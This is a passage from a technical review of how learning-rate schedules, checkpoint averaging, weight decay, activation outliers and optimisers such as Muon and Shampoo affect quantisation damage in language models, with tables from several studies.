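where η_max is the peak and η_min the final value, a tenth of the peak for Pythia. The rate falls slowly at first, fastest halfway through, and slowly again at the end. The last checkpoints in the Pythia fit come about two-thirds of the way through training, when the rate was down to about 30% of its peak. Within each model, every checkpoint with more tokens also had a lower learning rate, so the fit cannot separate the two.

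Ouyang and colleagues offer an explanation that fits either cause, data volume or learning-rate decay. They found that the weights change a lot between early checkpoints and very little between late ones, and argue that rounding pushes a late model's weights outside the narrow range they have recently occupied. But a lower learning rate also makes the weight changes smaller, whatever the amount of data. Checkpoints from the middle of a schedule also don't represent finished models well, because a finished model's learning rate has fully decayed. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues cite a similar problem in ordinary scaling laws, where two well-known estimates of the best balance between model size and data differed partly because of learning-rate schedules.

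Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate model for each amount of data and letting the cosine run to its end. But a longer run stretches the cosine, so the optimiser takes more steps at low learning rates. A 26-billion-token run has 17 times as many steps in its final tenth as a 1.5-billion-token run. Kumar and colleagues repeated the test with a linear decay, on their 30-million-weight model only, and the damage still grew with data. That rules out the cosine shape as the explanation, but the extra steps at low learning rates remain a possible one, because a linear decay over the whole run stretches in the same way.

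### Damage during six public training efforts

A learning-rate schedule with a long constant phase lets researchers separate the effect of training on more tokens from the effect of decay. In the warmup–stable–decay (WSD) schedule, the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run, and falls to a low value or zero in a comparatively short final phase. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues applied GPTQ at 3 and 4 bits, with groups of 128 weights, to hundreds of checkpoints from six families of public models, some trained with WSD and others with a cosine schedule.

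| Family | Weights (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Course of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 3 | 11 | Nearly flat at the constant rate, then a jump during decay |
| OpenSci | 1.3 | 1 | Sharp rise during decay |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13, 32 | 4–6 | Slow rise under a cosine, then a jump during a short linear decay |
| OLMo | 1, 7 | 2.5–3 | Rise as the rate falls |
| Amber | 7 | 1.3 | Sharp rise after a brief spike in uncompressed loss |
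| Apertus | 8 | 15 | Large and erratic from the start, with a rise during decay |

In SmolLM3, the most informative case, damage rose quickly at the start of training and then stayed almost level through about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. When the learning rate began to fall, damage climbed well above any earlier level, while the uncompressed model's loss dropped. Both fitted laws predict that damage more than triples between 1 and 10 trillion tokens. Even with different constants, they cannot fit this run unless the exponent on D is close to zero.

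Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues express damage as a share of the uncompressed loss. That loss falls during learning-rate decay, which slightly exaggerates the rise in damage, but the fall is too small to account for the rise. SmolLM3's average accuracy on 12 benchmarks followed the same pattern under 3-bit quantisation, with more fluctuation.

Results for the other model families are harder to interpret. OLMo 2's developers switched to higher-quality data when they began the linear decay, so either change could have made the model more fragile. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues could not identify the cause of Amber's spike, and they suspect numerical problems in Apertus or in its quantisation. The schedules were not randomly assigned, and models with different schedules usually also differ in data, size and other settings.

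Later stages of training can also increase or reduce the damage. In SmolLM3, the damage from 3-bit quantisation fell when the developers extended the length of text the model could handle, rose sharply after a stage of training on reasoning, and fell again during fine-tuning on example answers and on human preferences. Neither law covers these stages, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in theirs.

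### Controlled runs with different schedules

To isolate the effect of the learning-rate schedule, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-weight model on up to 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They held the learning rate at 0.003 and started separate decays to zero from intermediate points, producing finished models at several token budgets from roughly 12 billion upwards. Damage rose slightly during the constant phase and sharply during each decay. After decay, the models had about the same 4-bit damage, although the longest run used roughly eight times as many tokens as the shortest. The Pythia law predicts that damage would triple with eight times the tokens.

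The paper gives the length of the decays both as 1,900 steps and as 10% of the run, which would be about 19,000 steps in the longest run. The strength of the evidence depends on which length was used. If every decay lasted 1,900 steps, the experiment shows that extra tokens at a constant learning rate do little harm, but not what a longer decay would do. If each decay took 10% of its run, the result is stronger, because neither more tokens nor a longer decay increased the damage.

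The closest test of Kumar's claim is a rerun of the original experiment with models of 70 and 160 million weights. Under the original cosine schedule, damage grew with the number of training tokens, as Kumar and colleagues had found. Under a comparable WSD schedule, loss before compression was lower, and damage grew more slowly in the smaller model and not at all in the larger one. The growth in damage therefore depends on the learning-rate schedule.

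The peak learning rate also matters. In the 160-million-weight models, a higher peak consistently led to less damage, including when 0.003 was compared with 0.001. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo 2's 7-billion-weight architecture, with 250 billion tokens at each of four learning rates followed by 50 billion tokens of learning-rate decay. The damage was smaller overall, and higher rates again led to less damage, even when the models had equal loss before compression. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. Raising it also reduced damage at comparable loss, as Ahmadian and colleagues had reported in 2023, but had a smaller effect than raising the learning rate.

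However, a cosine run with a much higher peak learning rate ended with less damage and lower loss than WSD runs, although its rate also fell to a very small value. The damage evidently depends on more than the learning rate at any one moment, and a high rate earlier in training can apparently offset some of the harm from later decay. At 3 bits, the cosine runs lost some of this advantage near the end, as their uncompressed loss kept improving without a matching improvement in their quantised loss.

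### Curvature during the decay

Throughout their 160-million-weight runs, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues estimated the trace of the Hessian, which should be proportional to the damage from small random errors. Like the damage, it stayed stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the rate fell. Only the largest eigenvalue rose early in the constant phase, but all of the 25 largest rose during the decay. This fits the large increase in damage, because the effect of random errors depends little on the curvature in any single direction.

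With a higher peak learning rate, the quantised weights lay farther from the original ones, but the loss surface was so much flatter that quantisation still did less damage. The advantage of flatter surfaces was even greater at 3 bits, where the errors are larger.

The gradient could also explain the damage, because its length increases towards the end of training and its term in the Taylor expansion need not be zero. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tested this with AdamC, a variant of AdamW that corrects the increase. AdamC made the late spike in the gradient much smaller, but the damage was almost identical, so the gradient is an unlikely cause. The evidence for curvature is still a correlation, because the team did not manipulate curvature on its own. The schedule could affect the damage through something else that changes at the same time.

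### Averaging checkpoints instead of decaying

If learning-rate decay makes a model fragile, a developer might try averaging several checkpoints instead. Decay helps partly by reducing noise. At a high learning rate, the weights keep jumping around because each batch of text pulls them in a slightly different direction. Averaging also cancels some of this movement.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-weight model on 100 billion tokens at a constant learning rate and averaged its five latest checkpoints, saved 500 steps apart. At full precision, the averaged model was better than a single checkpoint but worse than the models trained with learning-rate decay. After 3-bit quantisation, the averaged model had a lower loss than all of them. They also averaged released checkpoints of OLMo-1B, and the averaged model performed better than the final model both before and after 4-bit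 quantisation.

Model soups average the weights of several training runs rather than several checkpoints from one run. The three larger OLMo 2 models are soups of runs that shared the main pretraining and then decayed the learning rate on different data. Quantising to 3 bits damaged the soups less than any of the runs averaged into them. The released SmolLM3 is a similar average, with 90% of the weight on the last fine-tuned version and 10% on an earlier checkpoint, and quantisation also damaged it less than either of those two models.

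*Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains when averaging checkpoints helps. The checkpoint saved d intervals ago gets a weight w_d, and the weights add up to 1. Older checkpoints have had less training, so the average lags the latest checkpoint by Σ d·w_d intervals. If the noise in different checkpoints is independent, averaging multiplies its variance by Σ w_d². With five checkpoints, the options compare as follows.

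| Average | Weights, newest first | Mean age | Noise variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest checkpoint only | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Linear | 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15, 1/15 | 1.33 | 24% |
| Uniform | 1/5 each | 2 | 20% |

Their theory predicts that the coarser the quantisation, the more lag is worth accepting to remove noise. They tested models of up to 1.3 billion weights, and on one with 125 million, the ranking of the linear and uniform averages did reverse between 4 bits and 2 bits. Neighbouring checkpoints are probably not fully independent, so averaging probably removes less noise than the table indicates.

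Panferov and colleagues found much less benefit from averaging in an independent test on Apertus-v1.1, a model with half a billion weights trained on 1.7 trillion tokens. They averaged the last few checkpoints, saved 1,000 steps apart during the decay. This reduced the damage from plain rounding by up to 10% and from GPTQ by up to 2%. Averaging made no clear difference when they followed quantisation with a short period of training that included the rounding, and they left it out of their final recipe. Averaging probably helped the 160-million-weight model more because that experiment used it in place of decay. Once the learning rate is low, checkpoints differ little, so averaging has less noise to remove.

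### Does decay trigger the damage?

Armstrong's *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) accepts that damage rises late in training but disputes that learning-rate decay alone causes it. Armstrong applied plain 4-bit rounding, in groups of 128, to all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-160M.

| Training step | Learning rate, share of peak | Uncompressed perplexity | Rise in perplexity at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
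| 10,000 | 99% | 40.1 | 7% |
| 70,000 | 57% | 33.7 | 11% |
| 83,000 | 44% | 34.4 | 19% |
| 100,000 | 29% | 34.0 | 47% |
| 120,000 | 16% | 34.9 | 158% |
| 143,000 | 10% | 35.3 | 517% |

Perplexity reached its minimum at step 77,000, with the learning rate still at half its peak, and damage began to rise steeply soon afterwards. Armstrong concludes that continuing to train after the model has stopped improving triggers this rise. Extreme weights do not seem to be responsible, since they became less prominent during most of it. Rounding to 8 bits never raised perplexity by more than 1%.

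The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate fastest at its midpoint, around step 72,000 for Pythia, so the damage began to rise sharply just after the steepest part of the decay. Pythia's training data also began to repeat at around step 98,000, and most of the increase in damage came after that. Ouyang and colleagues had excluded the later checkpoints for this reason. Pythia-160M is also unusual because its uncompressed perplexity got slightly worse as the learning rate fell, whereas SmolLM3's damage jumped while its loss was still improving.

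Armstrong also restarted training from step 70,000 under different schedules. Quantising to 4 bits raised perplexity by 16.7% when the learning rate returned to its peak every 10,000 steps, compared with 12.3% when the original cosine schedule continued. This shows that occasional high rates do not protect a model, but it does not rule out decay as a cause of the damage, because the rate decayed fully again after each return to its peak. The restarted runs are a poor guide to the original run because they used about 8,000 tokens per step instead of 2 million, and their uncompressed perplexity was about 44 instead of 34.

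### How far the reply goes

The schedule experiments produced models that matched in tokens, weights and bits but suffered different amounts of damage. This is strong evidence against a universal law in which damage depends only on those three quantities. Kumar and colleagues may still be right that longer training leads to more damage when developers use a cosine schedule over the whole run, at least at the small sizes that both groups tested.

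The evidence that data has no effect of its own is weaker. The 70-million-weight model still lost more with longer training under WSD. For the same number of tokens, it had more than twice as many tokens per weight as the 160-million-weight model, so data may begin to matter only when tokens greatly outnumber weights. SmolLM3's flat stretch is evidence against this, since it reached more than 3,000 tokens per weight. But its developers decayed the learning rate only at the end, and no one knows how fragile the model would have been had they decayed it after 2 trillion tokens. The 160-million-weight experiment tested the effect of earlier decay at about 600 tokens per weight. Testing it in current models would require decays of equal length from several points in a run of many trillions of tokens.

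Two later scaling laws concern models trained in low precision from the start, so they do not predict what PTQ does to a model trained at full precision. In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026), the limit that rounding places on what a model can represent depends on the model's size and number format, not on the number of tokens. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves, for a much simpler kind of model, that low precision can both add a fixed error and act like a reduction in data.

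Decay also lowers the uncompressed loss, so skipping it is rarely the best choice. Suppose it lowers that loss by 0.10 but doubles the damage, from 0.03 to 0.06 at 4 bits and from 0.20 to 0.40 at 3 bits. With decay, the 4-bit model's loss is then 0.07 lower and the 3-bit model's is 0.10 higher. The best schedule depends on the planned number of bits, which is consistent with checkpoint averaging beating decay at 3 bits but not at full precision. A shorter decay is a possible compromise, and Watts and colleagues varied its length in a 60-million-weight model trained on 192 billion tokens.

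## Controlled pretraining on weight decay, outliers and optimisers

The learning-rate schedule is one of many settings that developers choose before training a model. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) had already studied several others in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* by training the same architecture from scratch and changing one setting at a time. Many researchers then thought that language models inevitably develop activation outliers as they grow. Plain rounding of weights and activations to 8 bits did little harm to small models but badly damaged Meta's OPT models with more than about 6 billion weights. BLOOM, a public model with 176 billion weights, was much easier to quantise, so size could not be the whole explanation. But BLOOM and OPT differ in architecture, data, hardware and training settings, so comparing them could not show which difference mattered.

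### Weight decay, clipping, dropout and number format

Ahmadian and colleagues used models with 6 billion weights, because models with 410 million lost very little. They trained each one with AdamW for up to 75,000 steps, or about 39 billion tokens, and varied four settings:

- Weight decay was 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1.
- Gradient clipping, which scales down the gradient when its length exceeds a limit, was either off or set to a limit of 1.
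- Dropout, which sets a random share of the activations to zero at each training step, ranged from 0 to 0.8.
- The 16-bit number format for the training computations was fp16 or bf16. Bf16 spends 8 bits on the exponent and fp16 only 5, so fp16 turns very small numbers into zero sooner.

They then applied plain W8A8 rounding and averaged the scores on eight tasks. Unless the table lists a change, the model used bf16, a weight decay of 0.1, clipping and no dropout.

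| Change from the standard settings | Score at 16 bits | Score at 8 bits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.93 | 66.11 | +0.18 |
| Weight decay 0.01 | 65.42 | 65.90 | +0.48 |
| Weight decay 0.001 | 65.37 | 65.65 | +0.28 |
| No clipping | 65.99 | 65.90 | −0.09 |
| No clipping, weight decay 0.01 | 65.92 | 65.71 | −0.21 |
| No clipping, weight decay 0.001 | 66.21 | 65.38 | −0.83 |
| fp16 | 64.89 | 64.40 | −0.49 |
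| fp16, weight decay 0.01 | 64.91 | 63.87 | −1.04 |
| Dropout 0.1 | 64.96 | 65.14 | +0.18 |
| Dropout 0.4 | 64.17 | 63.98 | −0.19 |
| Dropout 0.8 | 51.17 | 50.93 | −0.24 |

The paper's best-known result comes from the three models without clipping. Damage, measured as the average relative change across tasks, was 1.36% at a weight decay of 0.001 and 0.09% at 0.1. The bf16 models with clipping show no such trend, so low weight decay seems to be harmful only when nothing else restrains the weights.

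All these effects are small. Rounding should not improve a model, so the gain of 0.48 points is presumably due to chance, and losses of that size could be too. One of the eight tasks has only 100 questions, and another, which asks for the last word of a passage, accounts for nearly half of the 0.83-point loss. The evidence on dropout is weak. The evidence on number format is the most convincing, since the fp16 model lost accuracy at both levels of weight decay and the bf16 model did not lose accuracy at either.

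Ahmadian and colleagues then trained larger models to completion with the standard settings. Their 52-billion-weight model scored 77.31 before W8A8 rounding and 77.39 after it, although the paper's introduction mentions a drop of about a quarter of a percent. OPT-66B, the closest OPT model in size, had lost about 42% on a similar set of tasks. This shows that a large model can be robust at 8 bits, but the team trained no 52-billion-weight model with worse settings, so we can't tell which setting made the difference at that size. The standard settings did not prevent damage at 4 bits. With plain rounding of the weights alone, the 52-billion-weight model lost 3.6 points, the 13-billion one 6.9 and the 6-billion one 5.9.

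### How outliers arise

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, represents each token as a list of up to several thousand numbers. Each position in the list is called a channel. In many trained models, the same few channels hold very large values for almost every token. Massive activations, a related problem, appear in a few layers, mostly on the first token or on punctuation.

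Suppose a token has 100 channels, of which 99 hold 1 or −1 and one holds 20. At 8 bits the rounding step is 20/127, or 0.16, and the small values change by about 6%. At 4 bits the step is 20/7, or 2.9, and all 99 small values become zero. One common measure of outliers is the max-to-median ratio, the largest magnitude divided by the median one, which is 20 here. Another is the excess kurtosis:

E[((x − μ)/σ)⁴] − 3

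Here μ is the mean of the values and σ is their standard deviation. The excess kurtosis is 0 for a normal distribution and about 60 in this example.

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trace the proposed causes of outliers to normalisation layers, attention and the optimiser. A typical normalisation layer divides a token's list by its overall size, then multiplies each channel by a learned gain. A gain of 10 makes a channel ten times larger relative to one with a gain of 1. Ahmadian and colleagues found that gains generally varied more in the models that lost more accuracy. But every gain in the fragile OPT-6B was exactly 1, so gains cannot be the only cause.

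Attention lets each token draw information from earlier tokens, in proportions that must add up to 1. When a part of the network has nothing useful to draw, it often puts nearly all the weight on an unimportant token, such as the first, which researchers call an attention sink. The sink's score must then be much higher than the other scores. Very large activations, or outliers, can produce this gap, but they aren't required, because the proportions depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of (0, −10, −10) and (5, −5, −5), for example, give identical proportions. The outlier-free model that Park and colleagues trained still had attention sinks, and its scores were more balanced around zero than those of a model trained with Adam.

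The evidence that the optimiser contributes to outliers is stronger. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and it moves the weight by about ηm/√v, where η is the learning rate. AdamW does the same and adds weight decay. If two weights have steady gradients of 3 and 0.1, Adam moves both by about η, whereas plain gradient descent would move the first 30 times as far as the second. Because Adam rescales each weight separately, its steps depend on the coordinate system defined by the network's channels, and the same gradient would lead to a different step if that system were rotated.

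*From Attention to Activation* (2024) uses this observation in OrthoAdam, an optimiser that rotates the gradient, computes Adam's averages in the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back. *S2D* (2026) cites evidence that outliers disappear under such a rotation without any loss of performance. It also cites an experiment in which excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed much lower with plain gradient descent.

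These mechanisms suggest why the settings in Ahmadian's experiments might matter. Weight decay reduces large weights and gains unless the gradient keeps pushing them up. It helps only if it shrinks the largest values proportionally more than the rest, because shrinking a whole matrix by the same factor would shrink the rounding step too. Gradient clipping limits how far one unusual batch of text can move the weights. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute the harm from fp16 to numerical instability. In one layer they examined, the rounding error in the activations was 6.9 times as large with fp16 as with bf16, and the largest singular value of the weight matrix was 4 times as large. It is less clear why dropout would increase damage.

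However, the number of outlier channels did not track the damage. None of the 6-billion-weight models had any by the usual definition, which requires values above 6 in many layers and tokens. With a threshold relative to each token's spread, the unclipped models with weight decays of 0.1 and 0.001 had two each, although only the 0.001 model lost much accuracy. The most fragile model had eight, but the fully trained model, which was robust at 8 bits, had seven.

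*TWEO* provides more direct evidence that outliers cause damage. The method adds a penalty on extreme activations to the training loss, which reduced the largest activations from over 10,000 to below 20. The models then worked well at W8A8 even with one fixed scale per activation matrix, a scheme that outliers normally make unusable.

### How Muon and Shampoo choose their steps

Muon and Shampoo treat the gradient of a weight matrix as a matrix, rather than rescaling each weight separately. Muon keeps a running average G of the gradients, with singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, and moves the weights in the direction UVᵀ, which sets every singular value to 1. If G has singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1, Muon moves the weights equally far along all three singular directions. Rotating the coordinates rotates Muon's step in the same way, so no channel has a special status.

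Computing the decomposition at every step would be slow. Muon instead scales G down and repeats a short calculation a few times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

This leaves U and V unchanged and turns each singular value σ into aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵. With the simple choice a = 1.5, b = −0.5 and c = 0, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00.

Shampoo also keeps a record of past gradients. It accumulates GGᵀ in a matrix L and GᵀG in a matrix R, and moves the weights in the direction L^(−¼) G R^(−¼). This shortens the step along directions in which the gradients have been large. If L and R contained only the current gradient, they would equal UΣ²Uᵀ and VΣ²Vᵀ, and Shampoo's step would be

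UΣ^(−½)Uᵀ · UΣVᵀ · VΣ^(−½)Vᵀ = UVᵀ

which is Muon's step. The two optimisers are therefore close relatives, and Shampoo's longer memory is the main difference.

That memory takes extra time and storage. In the tests by Vlassis and colleagues, one training step of a model with 1.5 billion weights took 12.9 seconds with AdamW, 13.1 with Muon and 16.4 with Shampoo. Shampoo also used 91 GB of memory, compared with 66 for AdamW and 61 for Muon. Developers are mainly interested in these optimisers because models learn faster with them, but the advantage shrinks as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen et al., 2026) found that optimisers of this type were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion weights and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

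### Six optimisers at equal loss

If outliers determine quantisation damage, an optimiser that produces smaller outliers should produce a more robust model. Vlassis and colleagues tested this with AdamW, Muon, Shampoo, PSGD, Scion and SOAP. They tuned the learning rate for each optimiser and model size, and trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight. At each size, they compared models at the lowest loss that all the optimisers could reach. The table repeats the W4A4 accuracies given earlier for models with 1.5 billion weights and adds those for the smaller models.

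| Weights | AdamW | Muon | PSGD | Scion | Shampoo | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 40.23 | 41.88 | 42.69 | 42.44 | 40.84 | 43.36 |
| 125 million | 45.15 | 45.23 | 47.39 | 46.04 | 45.68 | 46.35 |
| 350 million | 49.23 | 47.42 | 50.09 | 49.80 | 53.93 | 49.08 |
| 500 million | 55.17 | 50.60 | 54.01 | 52.14 | 55.65 | 50.91 |
| 760 million | 59.22 | 50.00 | 52.11 | 53.74 | 59.26 | 46.22 |
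| 1.5 billion | 62.51 | 47.75 | – | – | 63.88 | – |

Muon's deficit grows with model size. Shampoo's advantage over AdamW is much less certain, because it is 4.7 points at 350 million weights but only 0.04 at 760 million.

Rounding severely damaged even the best of these models. At 1.5 billion weights, it raised the loss from about 2.57 to 3.64 for Shampoo, 3.77 for AdamW and 9.73 for Muon, so Shampoo's perplexity nearly tripled. A higher loss did not always mean lower accuracy, since at 500 million weights Shampoo's model had both the highest loss and the highest accuracy after rounding.

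Among the six models with 760 million weights, those with larger outliers tended to keep more accuracy after rounding, the opposite of what would be expected if outliers caused the damage. Accuracy after rounding had a correlation of 0.62 with the max-to-median ratio and 0.70 with kurtosis. Networks trained with Muon had the lowest max-to-median ratios, and those trained with Shampoo had the highest. Vlassis and colleagues conclude that these measures fail to predict damage. With only six optimisers, however, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so these results do not establish a positive relationship either. The paper also measured outliers only at the output of the last transformer block, and outliers elsewhere in the network may matter more.

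### How errors grow from layer to layer

Vlassis and colleagues explain the result by following the rounding error through the network. Suppose a module (a layer or other component) computes f(h) from its input h in the original network. In the quantised network, the module computes f̂(ĥ), where ĥ is an input already altered by rounding in earlier modules. The error in the output is

Δ = f̂(ĥ) − f(h)

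Part of this error comes from the changed input and part from the changed module. The split depends on which change one makes first, so the paper averages the two orders:

a = ½[f̂(ĥ) − f̂(h) + f(ĥ) − f(h)]

b = ½[f̂(ĥ) − f(ĥ) + f̂(h) − f(h)]

The term a is the inherited error, b is the new error, and they add up to Δ. Dividing the squared length of Δ by the squared length of the original output gives the relative error R, which has three parts:

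R = A + B + C, with A = ‖a‖²/‖f(h)‖², B = ‖b‖²/‖f(h)‖² and C = 2⟨a, b⟩/‖f(h)‖²

C is the interaction between the inherited and new errors. It is positive if they point in similar directions and negative if they partly cancel.

For example, suppose a module multiplies a single number by 2, rounding changes the factor to 2.2, and earlier rounding has changed the input from 1 to 1.3. The output should be 2 but is 2.86, an error of 0.86. The inherited part is a = ½(0.66 + 0.60) = 0.63 and the new part is b = ½(0.26 + 0.20) = 0.23. This gives A = 0.099, B = 0.013 and C = 0.072, which add up to R = 0.185 apart from a rounding difference in the last digit.

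In nearly all modules of the 760-million-weight models, the inherited part A was much larger than the other two. How strongly each module amplifies the error it receives therefore matters most. The paper defines this amplification, or gain, as A divided by the R of the previous module. In the example, the relative error of the input was 0.3² = 0.09, so the gain is 0.099/0.09, or 1.1.

For a linear layer, the gain measures how much the matrix stretches the error relative to the signal. Suppose a matrix stretches one direction by 3 and a perpendicular one by 1. If the signal has equal components in both, its squared length grows by a factor of (9 + 1)/2 = 5. If an error lies along the first direction, its squared length grows by a factor of 9, so the gain is 9/5 = 1.8. An error along the second direction has a gain of 1/5 = 0.2. Five layers with a gain of 1.8 would increase the relative error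 19-fold.

Rounding barely changed the largest singular values of the weight matrices, so the differences in gain came from the directions of the errors and signals. Linear layers trained with Muon had the highest gains, and those trained with AdamW and Shampoo had the lowest. This may explain why the Muon models failed despite their small outliers. Vlassis and colleagues do not explain why training with Muon leads to higher gains.

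The relative error at the end of the network ranks the six optimisers in exactly the same order as their accuracy:

| 760 million weights | Shampoo | AdamW | Scion | PSGD | Muon | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final relative error R | 0.168 | 0.230 | 0.265 | 0.299 | 0.569 | 0.911 |
| Accuracy after rounding | 59.26 | 59.22 | 53.74 | 52.11 | 50.00 | 46.22 |

The correlation is −0.89, though with six models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to −0.99. A close relationship is unsurprising, because R measures how far the quantised network's output has moved from the original. One can calculate R only after quantising the model, so it is more useful for locating the damage than for predicting it.

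Outliers may still be harmful even though most of the error is inherited. All inherited error began as new error in an earlier module, so halving the new error everywhere would also reduce what later modules inherit. The analysis does show that small rounding errors can ruin a network that amplifies them.

### The gap narrows when training includes rounding

Vlassis and colleagues also trained models with each optimiser using QuEST, a QAT method that rounds both weights and activations to 4 bits. At 1.5 billion weights, the differences between optimisers became small:

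| Optimiser | Accuracy, full precision | Accuracy, 4-bit QAT | Rise in loss, QAT | Rise in loss, PTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 67.93 | 66.82 | 0.03 | 1.2 |
| Muon | 69.19 | 67.08 | 0.04 | 7.2 |
| Shampoo | 68.16 | 67.34 | 0.02 | 1.1 |

Muon still lost the most accuracy, which moved it from first place to second, but its accuracy no longer collapsed. Training with rounding may not explain all of the improvement, because QuEST also rotates the weights and activations and clips extreme values, which the plain PTQ test did not do.

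The team summarised the results across sizes in a scaling law. A model with N weights trained in 4 bits performs like a full-precision model with ρN weights, where ρ was 0.879 for Shampoo, 0.863 for AdamW and 0.852 for Muon. The uncertainty for Shampoo is 0.018, so its lead over AdamW may be due to chance. *Bit-by-Bit* (2026), which lowers the number of bits gradually during QAT, also found no consistent advantage for Muon over AdamW, as Muon's final perplexity was similar or slightly worse.

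### A model trained with Muon that survives 4 bits

Park and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about Muon. Their method, Outlier-Safe Pre-Training (OSP), combines three measures against outliers. The first is Muon. The second is a normalisation layer with a single learned gain for all channels, so it cannot enlarge one channel relative to the others. The third deals with any outliers from the embedding table, which they still train with Adam because using Muon there would slow training by another 6%. To spread these outliers out, they add a learned matrix after the table and another before the output layer. They merge both matrices into the neighbouring tables after training, so the finished model has no extra parts.

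They tested the measures on a Llama-style model with 1.4 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. The next table shows average scores on ten benchmarks before and after plain W4A4 rounding. For the last column, they also rotated the values inside the feed-forward blocks before rounding.

| Training | Excess kurtosis | 16 bits | W4A4 | W4A4 with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 41.5 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
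| Muon, including embeddings | 361 | 41.0 | 26.3 | 33.3 |
| Muon, Adam for embeddings | 1,575 | 41.5 | 29.4 | 38.6 |
| The same with embedding matrices | 703 | 40.0 | 31.0 | 36.3 |
| The same with single-gain normalisation | 67 | 41.8 | 36.6 | 38.6 |
| All three measures (OSP) | 0.04 | 41.4 | 37.9 | 39.1 |

A score of about 26 is close to guessing. The complete method lost only 3.5 points, and most of its advantage over plain Muon came from the new normalisation layer. Kurtosis predicted the damage fairly well but not perfectly, since the model trained entirely with Muon had fairly low kurtosis but the worst result after plain rounding.

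Park and colleagues then trained an OSP model and an Adam model on a trillion tokens each. The OSP model scored slightly lower before quantisation (44.4 against 45.9) but higher after plain W4A4 rounding (35.7 against 26.5). Twelve public models of similar size scored between 26.2 and 29.3 after the same rounding.

Better quantisers removed most of OSP's advantage. QuaRot and SpinQuant both rotate activations to spread out outliers, and SpinQuant also learns the rotations.

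| WikiText-2 perplexity at 4 bits | Adam | OSP |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 14,476 | 45.9 |
| Rotation in feed-forward blocks | 4,794 | 19.3 |
| GPTQ | 3,723 | 14.3 |
| QuaRot | 16.6 | 14.4 |
| SpinQuant | 14.9 | 13.7 |

With SpinQuant, the difference in loss is only about 0.09, so OSP is most useful to developers who need a simple quantiser. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) argues that a model that is slightly worse at 16 bits can be the better choice if it is much easier to quantise.

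### Where the two studies disagree

The two studies agree that a model trained with Muon and an ordinary architecture performs badly after plain W4A4 rounding. OSP succeeded after Park and colleagues also changed the architecture. They did not train a model with Adam and the other two measures, so their experiment does not establish how much of the result is due to Muon. Muon does seem to contribute something. Rotating the values in the feed-forward blocks rescued the plain Muon model but not the Adam model, which suggests that Muon confines the harmful outliers largely to those blocks.

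The real disagreement concerns Adam. AdamW's 1.5-billion-weight model kept an accuracy of 62.51 in the tests by Vlassis and colleagues, whereas Park's Adam model fell to guessing. Several differences could explain this:

- Vlassis and colleagues used the OLMo 2 architecture, which has extra normalisation inside attention that may limit extreme values.
- Park and colleagues trained Adam with a high peak learning rate of 0.005, and outliers increase with the learning rate.
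- Park and colleagues used a weight decay of only 0.01, which might have encouraged outliers.
- Park's smaller runs used about 70 tokens per weight, compared with 20 in the other study.

Neither study tests these explanations. The most informative experiment would be to train both architectures with Adam and with Muon, each with and without single-gain normalisation, and compare the eight models at equal loss.

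Muon can also reduce quantisation damage when it is used only for fine-tuning. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found that models fine-tuned with Muon lost less accuracy under GPTQ than those fine-tuned with Adam on six of eight benchmarks. The two sets of models had nearly identical weight distributions, and activation kurtosis was lower for Muon on only four benchmarks. The paper links the benefit to activation outliers, but these are unlikely to be the direct cause because GPTQ normally rounds only the weights.

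### Learning rates, outliers and weight-only rounding

Vlassis and colleagues found that a higher learning rate increased the max-to-median ratio of the activations for all six optimisers. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that higher learning rates reduce quantisation damage. These findings may be compatible, because Catalan-Tatjer's team rounded only the weights. Activation outliers then do not enlarge the rounding step, and the model can benefit from the flatter loss that comes with a high learning rate. At W4A4, which also rounds the activations, the larger outliers could cancel or outweigh this benefit.

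Vlassis and colleagues measured outliers at every learning rate but reported quantised accuracy only for the best one, so their results do not show which effect is stronger. If this explanation is right, a higher learning rate should help under W4A16 and under W4A4 with rotated activations, but should help less, or do harm, under plain W4A4. Quantising one set of models in all three ways would test this without new training.

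## Controlled pretraining for flatter minima

Developers choose the settings in the previous section mainly to make training fast and stable, so their effect on robustness is incidental. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) targets the sharpness of the loss directly, by looking for weights that keep the loss low even when they change slightly. It was introduced in 2021 to improve accuracy on new data, not to make compression easier.

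### How SAM works

Ordinary training minimises the loss L(w) at the weights w. SAM minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of w:

min_w max_{‖ε‖ ≤ ρ} L(w + ε)

Two minima with the same loss are equally good under the ordinary training objective, but the flatter one is better under SAM's because the loss around it stays lower.

Searching for the true maximum at every step would take too long, so SAM approximates it:

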